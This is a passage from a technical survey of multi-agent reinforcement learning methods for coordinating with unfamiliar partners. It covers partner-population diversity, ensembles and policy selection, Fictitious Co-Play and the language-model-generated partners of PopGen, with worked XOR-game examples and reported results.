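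The rule can also admit a saboteur in games with several moves. For example, a partner might refuse to work until it sees a plate in the odd place, and then always pick the plate up. The cook with the handshake is a best response to that partner. The cook plans to stop working if the plate isn't moved, but this partner always moves it, so the plan never affects their score and the rule accepts the cook. Training with the other policies in the set discourages such plans because it creates situations in which they would lose points. The paper does not prove that training always ends at policies that satisfy the rule.

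Estimates of how one learner affects another's updates are noisy and need large batches of games. Minimising cross-play between two policies took about twice as long as self-play, and adding the manipulators roughly tripled that time.

### How few partners are enough

Requiring policies to be incompatible is stricter than necessary for training an adaptive agent. Suppose a game has a convention X that scores 1 and a convention Y that scores 0.8, and mixed pairs score 0.7. An agent that meets a Y-player should switch to Y, so its training set should include a Y-player. But once X is in the set, the LIPO objective with λ = 0.5 gives 0.45 for Y and 0.5 for another copy of X. Y scores higher only when λ is above two thirds, and a larger λ also rewards sabotage more.

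Rahman et al. (2023), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, therefore judge a set of partners by how well the best response to each partner performs with the other partners. Agents trained on the resulting sets coordinated better with unfamiliar, nearly optimal teammates than agents trained on sets built with statistical measures of difference.

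*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* defines the responses worth training for as those in a minimum coverage set. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. In the XOR game, the minimum coverage set contains only "always A" and "always B", so two training partners are enough, one that mostly plays B and one that mostly plays A.

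Finding this set exactly requires a finite coverage set to prune. In a game with finitely many situations and actions, the deterministic policies form such a set, but with just ten situations and six actions there are about 60 million of them.

The paper's algorithm, L-BRDiv, instead looks for K responses and K partners at once. It maximises the score of each response i with its own partner, written R(i, i), under two conditions for every other pair j:

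$$R(j,i)+\tau \le R(i,i), \qquad R(i,j)+\tau \le R(i,i)$$

The first number identifies the response and the second identifies the partner. With its own partner, each response must score higher than every other response by a small margin τ. It must also score higher with its own partner than with any other partner. In the example, X and Y meet both conditions at any margin up to 0.1, but two copies of X fail because each does equally well with both partners.

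Every condition has its own weight, which rises while the set violates the condition and falls once it is met. These weights replace the single λ that LIPO's users tune by hand. They also weaken the incentive for sabotage, since pushing a cross-play score further below the margin brings no extra reward. The paper reports that L-BRDiv produced more robust agents than earlier methods in a wider range of two-player games, because a smaller share of its set was redundant. The practitioner still has to choose K, and if a game requires more than K different responses, the set will miss some of them.

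## Keeping the policies as candidates or combining them in an ensemble

Training produces several policies for the same role, but an agent can take only one action at a time. Different ways of turning these policies into a single action can give very different results.

### The options

The simplest option is to test every policy, keep the one with the highest score and delete the rest, as reward randomisation does before fine-tuning. This suits a search for a better solution, but it prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners only if the test partners resemble the ones it will meet.

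To keep all N policies, the program can pick one at random at the start of each episode, choosing policy k with probability w_k, and use it until the episode ends.

Averaging combines the policies at every step. The agent computes

$$\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,\pi_k(a\mid o)$$

where π_k(a | o) is the probability that policy k gives to action a after observation o, and the weights w_k add up to 1. The agent then either samples an action from π̄ or takes the most probable one. Sampling from π̄ amounts to drawing a new policy at random at every step. In a vote, each policy names its preferred action, and the agent takes the one with the most votes.

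The agent can also keep the policies separate and choose between them during play. This requires a selector, a rule or another network that picks the policy to follow next based on what has happened so far.

Finally, a single network can replace the whole set of policies. It receives an extra input, such as a random number, and can behave like a different policy for each value of that input.

| Option | Policies in memory | Policies to run at each step | Predictability | What the agent needs to know about its partner |
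|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select by test score | 1 | 1 | Same policy every time | Nothing during play, but the tests must include similar partners |
| Random draw per episode | N | 1 | Consistent within an episode | Nothing |
| Average or vote at each step | N | N | Can change course at any step if the policies disagree | Nothing |
| Select during play | N, plus the selector | 1, plus the selector | Changes when the selector does | Enough to tell one kind of partner from another |
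| One network for the set | About 1 | 1 | Depends on how often the extra input changes | Nothing if the input is random |

### Ten rounds of the XOR game

Suppose an agent and its partner play ten rounds of the XOR game, scoring 1 point in each round where their choices differ. The partner plays either A in every round or B in every round, with equal probability. The agent has two candidate policies, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, and it sees the score after each round.

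Both candidates have a perfect score in self-play, so test scores can't distinguish them. The agent ends up with an arbitrary one, which earns either 10 points or 0, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.

Drawing a policy at random before the first round gives the same average score and the same spread as a fixed choice. The two differ only when the agent meets the same partner again. A fixed candidate that scored 0 will score 0 in every later game with that partner, whereas a new draw succeeds half the time.

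If the agent averages the two candidates and samples from the result, it chooses A or B with equal probability in every round. Its expected score is still 5 points, but the standard deviation falls to 1.6. It scores between 3 and 7 in 89% of games and 10 in one game out of 1,024.

The agent does much better if it uses the score. It tries one candidate and switches to the other if the first round fails. It then earns 10 points if the first guess was right and 9 if it was wrong, or 9.5 on average.

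An agent takes longer to find the right candidate when there are more conventions. If the conventions are equally likely, the agent has a candidate for each, and a failure rules out only the candidate just tried, then with four conventions the agent expects 1.5 failures and averages a score of 8.5. With 24, it runs out of rounds in most games before finding the right candidate, and averages 2.3. If the agent can also see what its partner did, and this reveals the convention, it fails at most once. It then averages 9.25 with four conventions and 9.04 with 24. Observing the partner therefore helps more when there are more conventions.

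### A partner who also switches

Now suppose the partner also switches after every failure. If the first round succeeds, neither changes and they score 10. If it fails, both have chosen the same action, so both switch and choose the same action again. This repeats until the last round, so they score 0, and the average is back to 5.

Random switching breaks the symmetry. After a failure, let the agent switch with probability s and the partner with probability r. The next round succeeds if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability

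$$s(1-r)+r(1-s)$$

If s is one half, this is one half for any r. The expected number of failures over the ten rounds is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or just under 1, so the agent scores about 9.0. Compared with always switching, it scores half a point less with a partner who never changes and 4 points more with a partner who always does.

| How the agent uses its two candidates | Partner never switches | Partner switches after every failure | Partner switches half the time after a failure |
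|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed candidate, or one drawn per episode | 5.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Averaging and sampling at each step | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Switching after every failure | 9.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Switching half the time after a failure | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

A fixed candidate is a good choice if the partner adapts, since one adaptive player is enough. Two players could guarantee 9.5 by agreeing that only the first ever switches, but that agreement is itself a convention, and strangers may not share it. Averaging comes last or joint last in every column because a partner can't adapt to an agent without consistent behaviour.

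### When averaging helps

Combining policies helps when they follow the same convention and their errors are independent. Suppose each of five such policies picks a wrong action 10% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only if at least three of them err, which happens 0.9% of the time. Taking the most probable action under the averaged policy also reduces errors, but sampling from that average leaves the error rate at 10%, because it is equivalent to following one of the five at random. Voting doesn't help when all five make the same mistake, as they might in a situation that none of them met in training.

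When policies follow different conventions, their errors don't scatter around a common right answer. In the doorway example, three of the five runs let the left robot go first. A vote among the five always follows those three, so it behaves like one fixed candidate and fails with the same partners.

Mixing conventions can also produce behaviour that is worse than any of them. Suppose a cook has to reach a pot on the far side of a ring-shaped corridor, ten squares away in both directions. One policy always walks clockwise and the other always walks counterclockwise, so either arrives in ten steps. A cook that samples each action from the average of the two policies wanders back and forth and needs 100 steps on average. If the actions are numbers, such as steering angles, averaging them is worse still, because the average of steering left around an obstacle and steering right around it is driving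 straight into it.

Ensembles that work well in cooperative games therefore tend to come from a single training run. In *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023) gave each agent five value functions, networks that estimate the return of each action. The five train together with the same teammates, so they have little chance to learn conflicting conventions. At test time, the agent takes the action that most of them rate highest.

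The ensemble, called EMAX, has two more uses during training. The average of the five estimates serves as the learning target, which makes the updates less noisy. The agent also explores actions on which the estimates disagree. These tend to be actions that need a teammate's help, because their reward varies with what the teammate does, whereas the estimates soon become similar for actions whose reward doesn't depend on teammates.

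Across 21 tasks, EMAX improved the sample efficiency and final returns of three standard algorithms by 60%, 47% and 539% on average. The 539% gain is probably so large because the original algorithm scored close to zero on some tasks. All of EMAX's three techniques contribute to these gains, so the figures don't measure the benefit of voting alone.

The members of such an ensemble can also become too similar to correct each other's errors. *Ensemble-MIX* (Danino and Shimkin, 2025) cites earlier findings that ensemble members often converge to similar solutions. The method trains a group of critics for each agent and adds a term that keeps their estimates apart, so a smaller group is enough. The critics still evaluate the same team but are meant to make different errors.

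### Games against an opponent

The inconsistency that makes averaging useless to a partner becomes an advantage in a competitive game. In a competitive version of the example, with the same ten rounds and two candidates, the other player scores when the choices match. This opponent knows the agent's rule and remembers the earlier rounds, and lacks only the results of the agent's random draws.

| How the agent uses its two candidates | Opponent always plays the same action | Opponent has studied the agent |
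|---|---|---|
| One fixed candidate | 5.0 | 0 |
| One candidate drawn per episode | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Averaging and sampling at each step | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Random start, switching after every failure | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Random start, switching half the time after a failure | 9.0 | 3.4 |

The opponent wins every round against a fixed candidate. If the agent draws one candidate for the whole episode, the opponent has to guess only in the first round. An agent that always switches after a failure is just as predictable after the first round. Only sampling a candidate in every round guarantees 5 points, because earlier rounds don't help the opponent predict the next one. This is the coin-toss equilibrium, which was a poor outcome in the cooperative game.

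The same reasoning applies to policies that beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player who always plays rock loses to paper, but choosing at random, with equal probability, among an always-rock, an always-paper and an always-scissors player breaks even on average against any opponent. How often to draw a new policy depends on how quickly the opponent learns. Lowe and colleagues drew their sub-policies once per episode, which is enough against an opponent that cannot adapt within an episode.

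An agent that plays unpredictably fails to exploit a weak opponent. Against an opponent that always plays the same action, sampling scores 5 points and switching scores 9.5. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) tries to get some of the benefits of both exploiting an opponent and being hard to exploit. It trains the agent against a model of its current opponent, but restrains that model so that the agent doesn't overfit to it. In tests with two competing simulated robots, the agent adapted to its opponent and remained hard for others to exploit.

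### A predictor that learns which policy to use

In most games, one failed round is not enough to identify the partner's convention, so the agent needs a learned selector. Wang and Wu added one to MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*. Their method, PAMADDPG, assumes that developers know the possible scenarios during training, such as different wind conditions, but the agents have to work out during play which scenario they are in.

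For each scenario, the method trains several policies per agent, which can start from different weights and train with different partners. It keeps them all as candidates because the other agents may have settled on a different local optimum. Each agent also has a policy predictor, a network with memory that assigns each candidate a probability based on the agent's own observations so far. At every step, the agent follows the most probable candidate.

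The predictor is trained on stored episodes, each labelled with the policy that was training at the time, so it learns to recognise which policy's training a sequence of observations came from. If each policy is the best one for its own scenario, this is a reasonable substitute for learning which policy would score best. In real play, though, the predictor may change its choice several times, so the observations can come from a mixture of candidates, and it was not trained on such sequences.

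Wang and Wu tested the method on three games with simple simulated bodies. Each game had three scenarios, which differed in wind in keep-away and cooperative navigation, and in the two sides' speed and acceleration in predator–prey. Each test ran for 10,000 episodes with a randomly chosen scenario. The comparison methods trained one policy per agent, MADDPG on all the scenarios equally and its variant M3DDPG for the worst case.

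PAMADDPG had the best overall score in all three games, but it did not win every scenario. In keep-away it won clearly in the two windy scenarios and did about as well as the others without wind. Wang and Wu attribute this to the single policies having fitted the calm scenario. In predator–prey it scored slightly below MADDPG in one scenario and slightly below M3DDPG in another. Wang and Wu's explanation is that the game is very competitive and the predictor needs time to recognise the scenario. The same kind of delay causes the failed first round in the XOR game, and it matters more when early mistakes are hard to repair.

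The experiment supports selecting a policy during play, but mainly when the environment changes. The scenarios changed the weather and the bodies, and the other agents changed their behaviour in response. Wang and Wu did not test two conventions that work equally well in the same environment. The predictor also had a memory, whereas the single policies were plain two-layer networks, so some of the gain may come from the memory.

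### Inferring what the partner intends to do

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) tests selection more directly. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend. The paper's method, TBS, has four steps.

1. Train a pool of partner pairs. Ni and colleagues trained ten per kitchen in Overcooked, with random extra rewards to make them differ.
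2. Group the pairs by how well they cooperate when they swap partners.
3. Train one specialist for each group, as a best response to the partners in it.
4. During play, infer which group the new partner resembles and follow that group's specialist.

To measure how similar two pairs A and B are, Ni and colleagues divide their total cross-play score by their total self-play score:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{X_{AB}+X_{BA}}{X_{AA}+X_{BB}}$$

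Here X_AB is the average score when the first player comes from pair A and the second from pair B. In the doorway matrix, runs 1 and 2 have a similarity of 18/20, or 0.9, and runs 1 and 4 have 3/20, or 0.15. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pairs into groups and chooses the number of groups itself. It found three groups in the kitchen called Large Room.

The selector consists of several networks that predict the partner's next meaningful action, such as picking up an onion or putting one in a particular pot. One network learns from all the partners, and each of the others learns from one group. At every step, the program measures how far each group's prediction is from the general one and adds this to a running total for that group. The agent follows the specialist for the group with the smallest total. The agent starts with a random specialist because it has not yet seen the partner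 do anything. The program doesn't compare the predictions with what the partner does, so the choice depends on the general network having recognised the partner from its earlier behaviour.

Ni and colleagues tested TBS with ten held-out partners per kitchen. They compared it with a single best response to the whole pool, a policy chosen at random from the pool, and an oracle, meaning the partner's own training partner. TBS matched or beat the single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. Choosing a policy at random did much worse.

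They also varied the design:

- In Counter Circuit, the hardest kitchen, they raised the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both TBS and the single best response improved, and TBS improved more.
- Fixing the number of groups anywhere from two to five left the average scaled score between about 0.7 and 0.8.
- Choosing a specialist at every step worked best, and scores generally fell as the interval between choices grew towards 400 steps.
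- Using the whole game so far to identify the partner generally worked better than using only recent steps.

The last result depends on partners who do not adapt. In the ten-round example, an agent benefits from trusting old evidence if its partner never switches, but that evidence becomes misleading if the partner changes its behaviour. Ni and colleagues point out that a shorter memory lets the agent follow such changes, but they tested it with partners whose policies were fixed.

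The gain over a single best response takes extra computing. For one kitchen, training the pool took about 2 hours on a graphics processor, each best response took 1 to 2 hours, and the prediction networks took 1 to 3. Three groups therefore take 6 to 11 hours, compared with 3 to 4 for a single best response. The specialists also had about three times as much training in total as the policy they beat, which may account for part of the difference. The held-out partners came from the same training method as the pool, so the results may not carry over to people or to partners from other methods. The error bars cover only variation between test games.

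A small signalling game shows why specialists can help. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob can pass for no points or guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong. He learns the true number after each of the 16 rounds. Each Alice may use a different code, and 24 codes give every number its own letter. With any of these 24, a Bob with memory could score about 13 out of 16 by passing on each new letter until he has seen three, then working out the fourth by elimination. Ordinary training didn't reliably find this policy. The single best response that Ni and colleagues trained did about as well as TBS when the pool was small but fell behind as it grew.

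### Random mixtures as practice partners

An ensemble that plays badly can still be useful as a training partner. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) creates a new Overcooked partner in every training round by averaging the action probabilities of policies in the population with random weights. This provides an unlimited number of partners without training more policies.

PECAN builds its population of partners with the entropy method of Zhao and colleagues and divides it into untrained, half-trained and finished checkpoints. It mixes policies only within a group, because mixtures across groups tended to fall into two clusters and were less varied. A fourth group contains only a copy of the learning agent. PECAN picks a group more often when the agent scores poorly with it. Early in training, most partners are single policies so that the agent can learn the basics, and mixtures become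 more common later.

The agent also has a classifier that uses earlier games to estimate whether its partner is weak, medium or strong, and the policy takes this estimate as an input. The estimate changes only between episodes, so the classifier can't help in the first game with a new partner.

Lou and colleagues tested the PECAN agent in five kitchens with a partner that imitates people. It outperformed five earlier methods in every kitchen, by 26.8% in Asymmetric Advantages, the largest margin, but only slightly in Cramped Room, where an agent needs less help from its partner. Without the mixtures, the average score fell by 18.1 points, and without the classifier by 14.4. Replacing the estimate with a random one also lowered the score, so the agent was using the estimate. Lou and colleagues ran PECAN and its closest rival, the method of Zhao and colleagues, four times each and took the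 other scores from an earlier paper.

They also had 15 people play with the agents. PECAN scored highest, and the players preferred it to the agent from Zhao and colleagues' method and rated it more adaptive. Recordings from Asymmetric Advantages show one reason. The agent is close to both pots and the serving counter, so it should serve from both. PECAN's agent took 57% of its dishes from the first pot and 43% from the second, and served 12.25 dishes. The other agent took 89% from the first pot and served 6.75 dishes.

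Random mixtures probably add few new conventions. In the XOR game, the best response to any mixture of "always A" and "always B" is still one of those two. Mixtures do add unusual situations and intermediate levels of skill, which are useful in the original Overcooked, where unfamiliar states are the main difficulty. There is less reason to expect the same gain in a game where partners have to agree on what a signal means.

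Varied opponents help in competitive games for a similar reason. Shen and How's 2019 work on opponent modelling compared policies trained against one opponent with a policy trained against four. The policy trained against all four earned the least during training but the most in the final test.

### One network for the whole set

Storing and running many separate policies takes a lot of memory and computation. *Implicit Ensemble Training for Efficient and Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2023) replaces the set with a single network. The network includes a latent variable, an internal quantity with a random value, and different values give different policies. Developers therefore don't have to limit the ensemble to a small number of policies in advance, and the policies share most of what they learn.

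In competitive board games and simulated robot contests, the single network coped better with unseen opponents than a standard ensemble, learned from fewer games and needed less computation. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Scenarios* (2022), presents the same approach as a much more efficient way to train against deceptive or hostile opponents. These are competitive settings, where the rule from the ten rounds favours a mixture of policies, so the results don't show that one network can hold several incompatible ways of cooperating.

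Giving a network an extra input doesn't guarantee that it will produce different behaviours. The behaviour of Tang and colleagues' single network hardly changed with the reward weights, and Hui and colleagues needed an extra training term to make partners that shared a network behave differently.

Sharing experience can also weaken the individual policies. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* reports that the members of a diverse ensemble that learn from each other's data can each perform much worse than a single agent trained alone, mainly because each member learns mostly from games that other members played. The experiments are single-agent, but the finding matters for choosing between candidates and an ensemble. A vote can make up for weak members, whereas an agent that selects one candidate depends on that candidate being good.

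A single network can hold several conventions for a whole team if one developer controls every agent and the agents can communicate. If two robots each independently picked one of two conventions at random, they would disagree half the time. Fu and colleagues avoid this in the Bridge game with an autoregressive policy, in which one agent sees the other's action before choosing its own. When the agents stood at opposite ends of the bridge, the entropy of the choice was 0.74 for the autoregressive policy, close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two options, and 0.01 for separate policies, which always sent the same agent first. The autoregressive agents could use either solution without colliding, but the method doesn't work with a stranger, who won't announce each action in advance.

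## Training one adaptive policy against the whole set

The set can also be used only as training partners. The practitioner freezes every policy in it and trains one new policy to play well with all of them. Only the new policy is deployed, so it needs no more memory than any other single network. It also has no separate selector, because it adapts to its partners itself.

### The objective and the training loop

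If the set contains K frozen policies, the new policy π_φ, with weights φ, maximises its average return over them:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_\phi,\pi_k)$$

J(π_φ, π_k) is the expected return when partner k plays the other role. A policy that reaches the maximum is a best response to the population. Training takes five steps.

1. Freeze all the policies in the set.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one of them as the partner and keep it until the episode ends.
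3. Let the new policy play with it and record what happens.
4. After enough episodes, update the new policy by ordinary policy gradient and leave the partners unchanged.
5. Repeat until the score stops rising, then test with held-out partners.

Freezing the partners' policies makes the new policy adjust to them. If the partners kept learning, they would also adjust to the new policy, and the whole group could drift to one convention, like the pool of walkers in the corridor.

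Varied partners make the updates noisy, because the same action can be right with one partner and wrong with the next. Yu and colleagues trained their Overcooked policies on 300 games in parallel. With only 50 or 100, training became unstable, and in three of the five kitchens it failed.

### What the policy has to find out during play

Zhao and colleagues point out that, for the agent in training, its partner is part of an environment that the agent observes only partially. The agent can't directly observe which partner it has and must infer this from the partner's earlier actions, so its policy needs memory. Strouse and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both used recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past observations from each step to the next.

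Suppose the set for the ten-round XOR game has two partners, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Any policy without memory averages 5 points. A policy with memory can learn to switch after a failed first round, which averages 9.5. Training can find this rule without anyone programming it, because it is the best response to the set.

Tang and colleagues stress that the policy's input must not reveal which partner it is facing. If each partner came with a number, the policy could memorize a response to each one ("partner 1, play B") without ever watching how the partner plays. Those responses would be useless with a new partner, which has no number.

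The critic can take the partner's identity as input, since it is used only during training. In the example, a policy that opens with A earns 10 points with one partner and 9 with the other. A critic without that input predicts 9.5 for both, and its errors add noise to the updates. Tang and colleagues found that giving the critic the opponent's identity made training much more stable, and that a critic with a separate output for each opponent worked best.

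*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. During training, the agent finds out which group of similar strategies its partner belongs to, so it can learn a response for each group. With a new partner, it has to infer the group.

As the corridor showed, a single simultaneous move gives the policy nothing to infer from. The expected reward then depends on the partner only through its probability of choosing each action, so

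$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi_\phi,\pi_k) = J(\pi_\phi,\bar\pi)$$

where π̄ is the average of all the partners' policies. Training against the whole set is the same as training against one average partner. If three of five walkers in the corridor keep right and two keep left, the best response is to keep right, which fails 40% of the time. More partners change only the percentage.

Tang and colleagues tested whether adaptive policies change their play in longer games. In Monster-Hunt, they trained the policy with four partners and tested it with four others. With a partner that tried to hunt with it, the policy averaged 20.9 joint catches and 3.3 apples per episode. With one that only ate apples, it averaged 2.7 joint catches and 13.6 apples. In Agar.io, they replaced the opponent halfway through the game. When the opponent switched from cooperative to competitive, the policy earned 0.7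 in the second half, close to the 0.8 of a purely competitive specialist. When the opponent switched from competitive to cooperative, it earned 2.5, compared with 3.6 for a cooperative specialist and 1.1 for a competitive one, so it gained only part of the benefit of cooperation. These are averages of three repeats, with standard deviations of about 0.7.

Training with frozen partners doesn't prepare the policy for partners who also adapt, as people do. If two copies of the XOR policy both open with A, both change to B and stay there, so they score 0, like the two players who switched after every failure. Adding a copy of the learning policy to the training partners would at least expose it to this case.

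### Averages and hard partners

An average can hide a partner with whom the policy always fails. Suppose training could produce either of these two policies:

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Partner 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| Policy Y | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

The objective favors X, which also happens in practice. In an Overcooked test by Teiletche and colleagues, policies trained with self-play partners averaged 63 points over four test partners, but they scored 242 with one, 12 with another, and 0 with the other two.

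Zhao and colleagues argue that drawing partners with equal probability encourages this, because the easy partners bring in most of the return. They draw the hard ones more often:

$$p_k = \frac{r_k^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j^{\beta}}$$

Here r_k is the partner's rank, from 1 for the partner the policy currently scores highest with to K for the one it scores lowest with. Ranks give steadier training than raw scores. β sets how strongly training favors the harder partners. With four partners and β = 1, the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and policy X averages only 120 points under its own shares, so Y is now better. With β = 3, the hardest partner gets 64% of the games. At β = 0 all partners are equally likely. As β grows, the method approaches training only with the current worst partner, which raises the minimum score instead of the average.

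Zhao and colleagues also prove that if some partner in the set behaves almost like a given human, the policy's worst score over the set gives a lower bound on its score with that human. This guarantee depends on the set containing such a partner, which no rule for sampling from the set can ensure.

In the experiments, agents played with a policy that imitates people, and the best results in all five kitchens needed both the entropy bonus and the preference for hard partners. This preference is fairly mild at β = 1, where the hardest of K partners gets a share of 2/(K + 1), less than twice an equal share of 1/K.

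The sampling rule also favours weak partners over partners with unfamiliar conventions. Zhao and colleagues trained with 15 partners, made up of three checkpoints from each of five policies. If the five beginner checkpoints have the lowest scores, they appear in 54% of games at β = 1. The adaptive policy may learn nothing from some of those games. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither cook can make soup alone, no response to an untrained partner scores well, so the rule keeps selecting that partner.

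### Fictitious Co-Play with people

Strouse and colleagues trained their agent for a billion steps with partners drawn uniformly at random from the 96 frozen policies (32 runs, three checkpoints each). They compared it with three baselines that used the same learning algorithm and network but different partners. Self-play agents trained with themselves, and population-play agents trained in a pool of 32, all of which kept learning. Behavioural cloning play, the only one of the four methods that needed human data, trained an agent with a model that imitates recorded human games.

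The 114 participants, recruited online, each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, with the agents in random order. After every second game, they rated their preference between their last two partners on a five-point scale. They earned 10 cents for every dish served, so the average bonus of $6.74 equals a little over three dishes per game.

The table compares Fictitious Co-Play with each alternative using t statistics. A t statistic is the difference between two agents divided by its standard error, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 2.

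| Compared with | Dishes delivered | Players' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Behavioural cloning play | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play without the early checkpoints | 14.4 | 3.0 |

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered clearly more dishes than teams with any other agent. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but less clearly. The preference for it over behavioural cloning play has a p-value of 0.047, which would not be significant after correcting for four comparisons. In two kitchens, players sometimes preferred other agents.

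Teams with the population-play and behavioural-cloning agents delivered about the same number of dishes, but players clearly preferred the behavioural-cloning agent, which had trained with a model of people.

The recorded games show part of what the players were responding to. In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used its favourite pot about 55% of the time and people about 57%, while the other agents relied heavily on one pot. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. Several players complained of partners who stood still until the player moved out of the way. People moved little, and slow partners are common among untrained and half-trained policies but rare among fully trained ones, which would explain why removing the checkpoints hurt performance so much.

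### A manager with several responses

Training against a varied set doesn't guarantee an adaptive policy. Ni and colleagues argue that a single network often settles on one compromise strategy that works tolerably with every partner. Adapting requires several strategies and a long memory of the partner's behaviour. Recognising the partner brings no reward until the policy has different strategies to choose between. The compromise is quicker to learn, so it becomes a local optimum.

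Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, split the agent into two levels that train together. A manager picks one of four to six sub-policies, depending on the kitchen, and a second network acts according to that choice for 20 to 40 steps before the manager picks again. The partners are 16 self-play policies with three checkpoints each, trained with a bonus for differing from one another. Unlike the specialists of Ni and colleagues, the sub-policies have no assigned group of partners, so nothing forces them to differ. The manager therefore earns an extra reward when its choice changes the agent's behaviour:

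$$r^{\text{inf}} = D_{KL}\left[\pi(a\mid z,s)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{z'}\pi(a\mid z',s)\,\pi_{\text{high}}(z'\mid s)\right]$$

z is the chosen sub-policy and π_high is the manager. The reward measures how far the chosen sub-policy's action probabilities are from the average over all the sub-policies. It is 0 if they all behave alike.

With a partner that imitates people, the hierarchical agent averaged 134 points over five kitchens, compared with 123 for a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained on the same partners and 101 for an agent trained with a human model. Without the extra reward that made its sub-policies behave differently, the hierarchical agent averaged 116, so the manager and sub-policies alone were no improvement over Fictitious Co-Play. Training also gave the hierarchical agent small rewards for handling onions and a penalty whenever its partner delivered a soup. Loo and colleagues mention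 these rewards and the penalty only for their own agent, so they may account for some of its lead.

In a study with 72 people, teams with the hierarchical agent scored 19 points more per game than teams with Fictitious Co-Play, and 64 more than teams with the agent trained on a human model. A delivered soup is worth 20 points, so these gains are about one and three extra soups per game. The advantage over Fictitious Co-Play came mainly from two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Players also preferred the hierarchical agent overall.

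### PopGen: partners written as program code

All these agents depend on the partners that training happened to produce. PopGen (Teiletche et al., October 2026) instead uses a language model to generate the partners, then trains one policy against them. The method has three stages.

In the first request, the model reads a description of the game and proposes ways to play it, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. It writes about twice as many descriptions as needed and estimates a probability for each, which encourages unusual answers. In the second request, it merges them into the best set. Teiletche and colleagues score quality by how realistic, relevant and specific each description is, and diversity by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. For sets of 30 behaviours, PopGen scored 12.7 out of 15 for quality and 0.73 for diversity. Requesting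 each behaviour separately gave better descriptions (14.5) that were much more alike (0.45).

In the second stage, the model turns each description into a short program that chooses the agent's actions. The program plays several games with a fixed scripted partner. A model that can read images then uses screenshots and game records to classify whether the play in each game matches the description. If too few games match, another model identifies the fault and the first one rewrites the program. In tests with up to five attempts, the best programs matched their descriptions in 80% of games from the starting positions used for checking, but in 66% of games from new ones.

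The language model can instead write a reward function, which is used to train a neural network partner. This took 48 minutes per partner, compared with eight seconds for a partner written as code, and the trained partners played as described in only 43% of games. Policies trained with the code partners also scored higher in all four test games.

In the last stage, a recurrent policy trains against four of these frozen programs, and the ranking rule, at β = 1, draws the hard ones more often. Teiletche and colleagues compared this policy with policies trained on four other kinds of set: plain self-play runs, the same runs with their checkpoints (Fictitious Co-Play), a maximum-entropy population, and CoMeDi's incompatible conventions. They tested the policies in the landmark game, Overcooked in a large room, foraging, and predator–prey. In foraging, two agents combine their strength to collect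 food. In predator–prey, each agent can catch rabbits alone for 0.5 points or join the other to catch a stag for 2.

Each policy then played with four unfamiliar partners per game. The table shows each policy's score with its worst partner, as the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Training partners | Landmarks | Foraging | Predator–prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
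| Self-play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

PopGen has the highest figure in every column, but its lead is clear only in predator–prey. In the landmark game it ties with CoMeDi, and in foraging its lead over Fictitious Co-Play is much smaller than the spread.

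The average of 31.2 makes the Overcooked result look more reliable than it is. Scores in Overcooked can't be negative, so for five scores to have this average and spread, one must be at least 82, which leaves the other four averaging less than 19. Most PopGen policies therefore still scored low with at least one partner, whereas every CoMeDi policy scored about 11 in its worst case.

PopGen averaged 121 points across the four Overcooked partners, and CoMeDi averaged 86. PopGen's lead comes from one partner, which loads onions and starts the pot but never serves. With that partner, PopGen scored 341 and CoMeDi 81. CoMeDi did better with the two partners that only plate and serve, scoring 141 and 112 while PopGen scored 53 with each.

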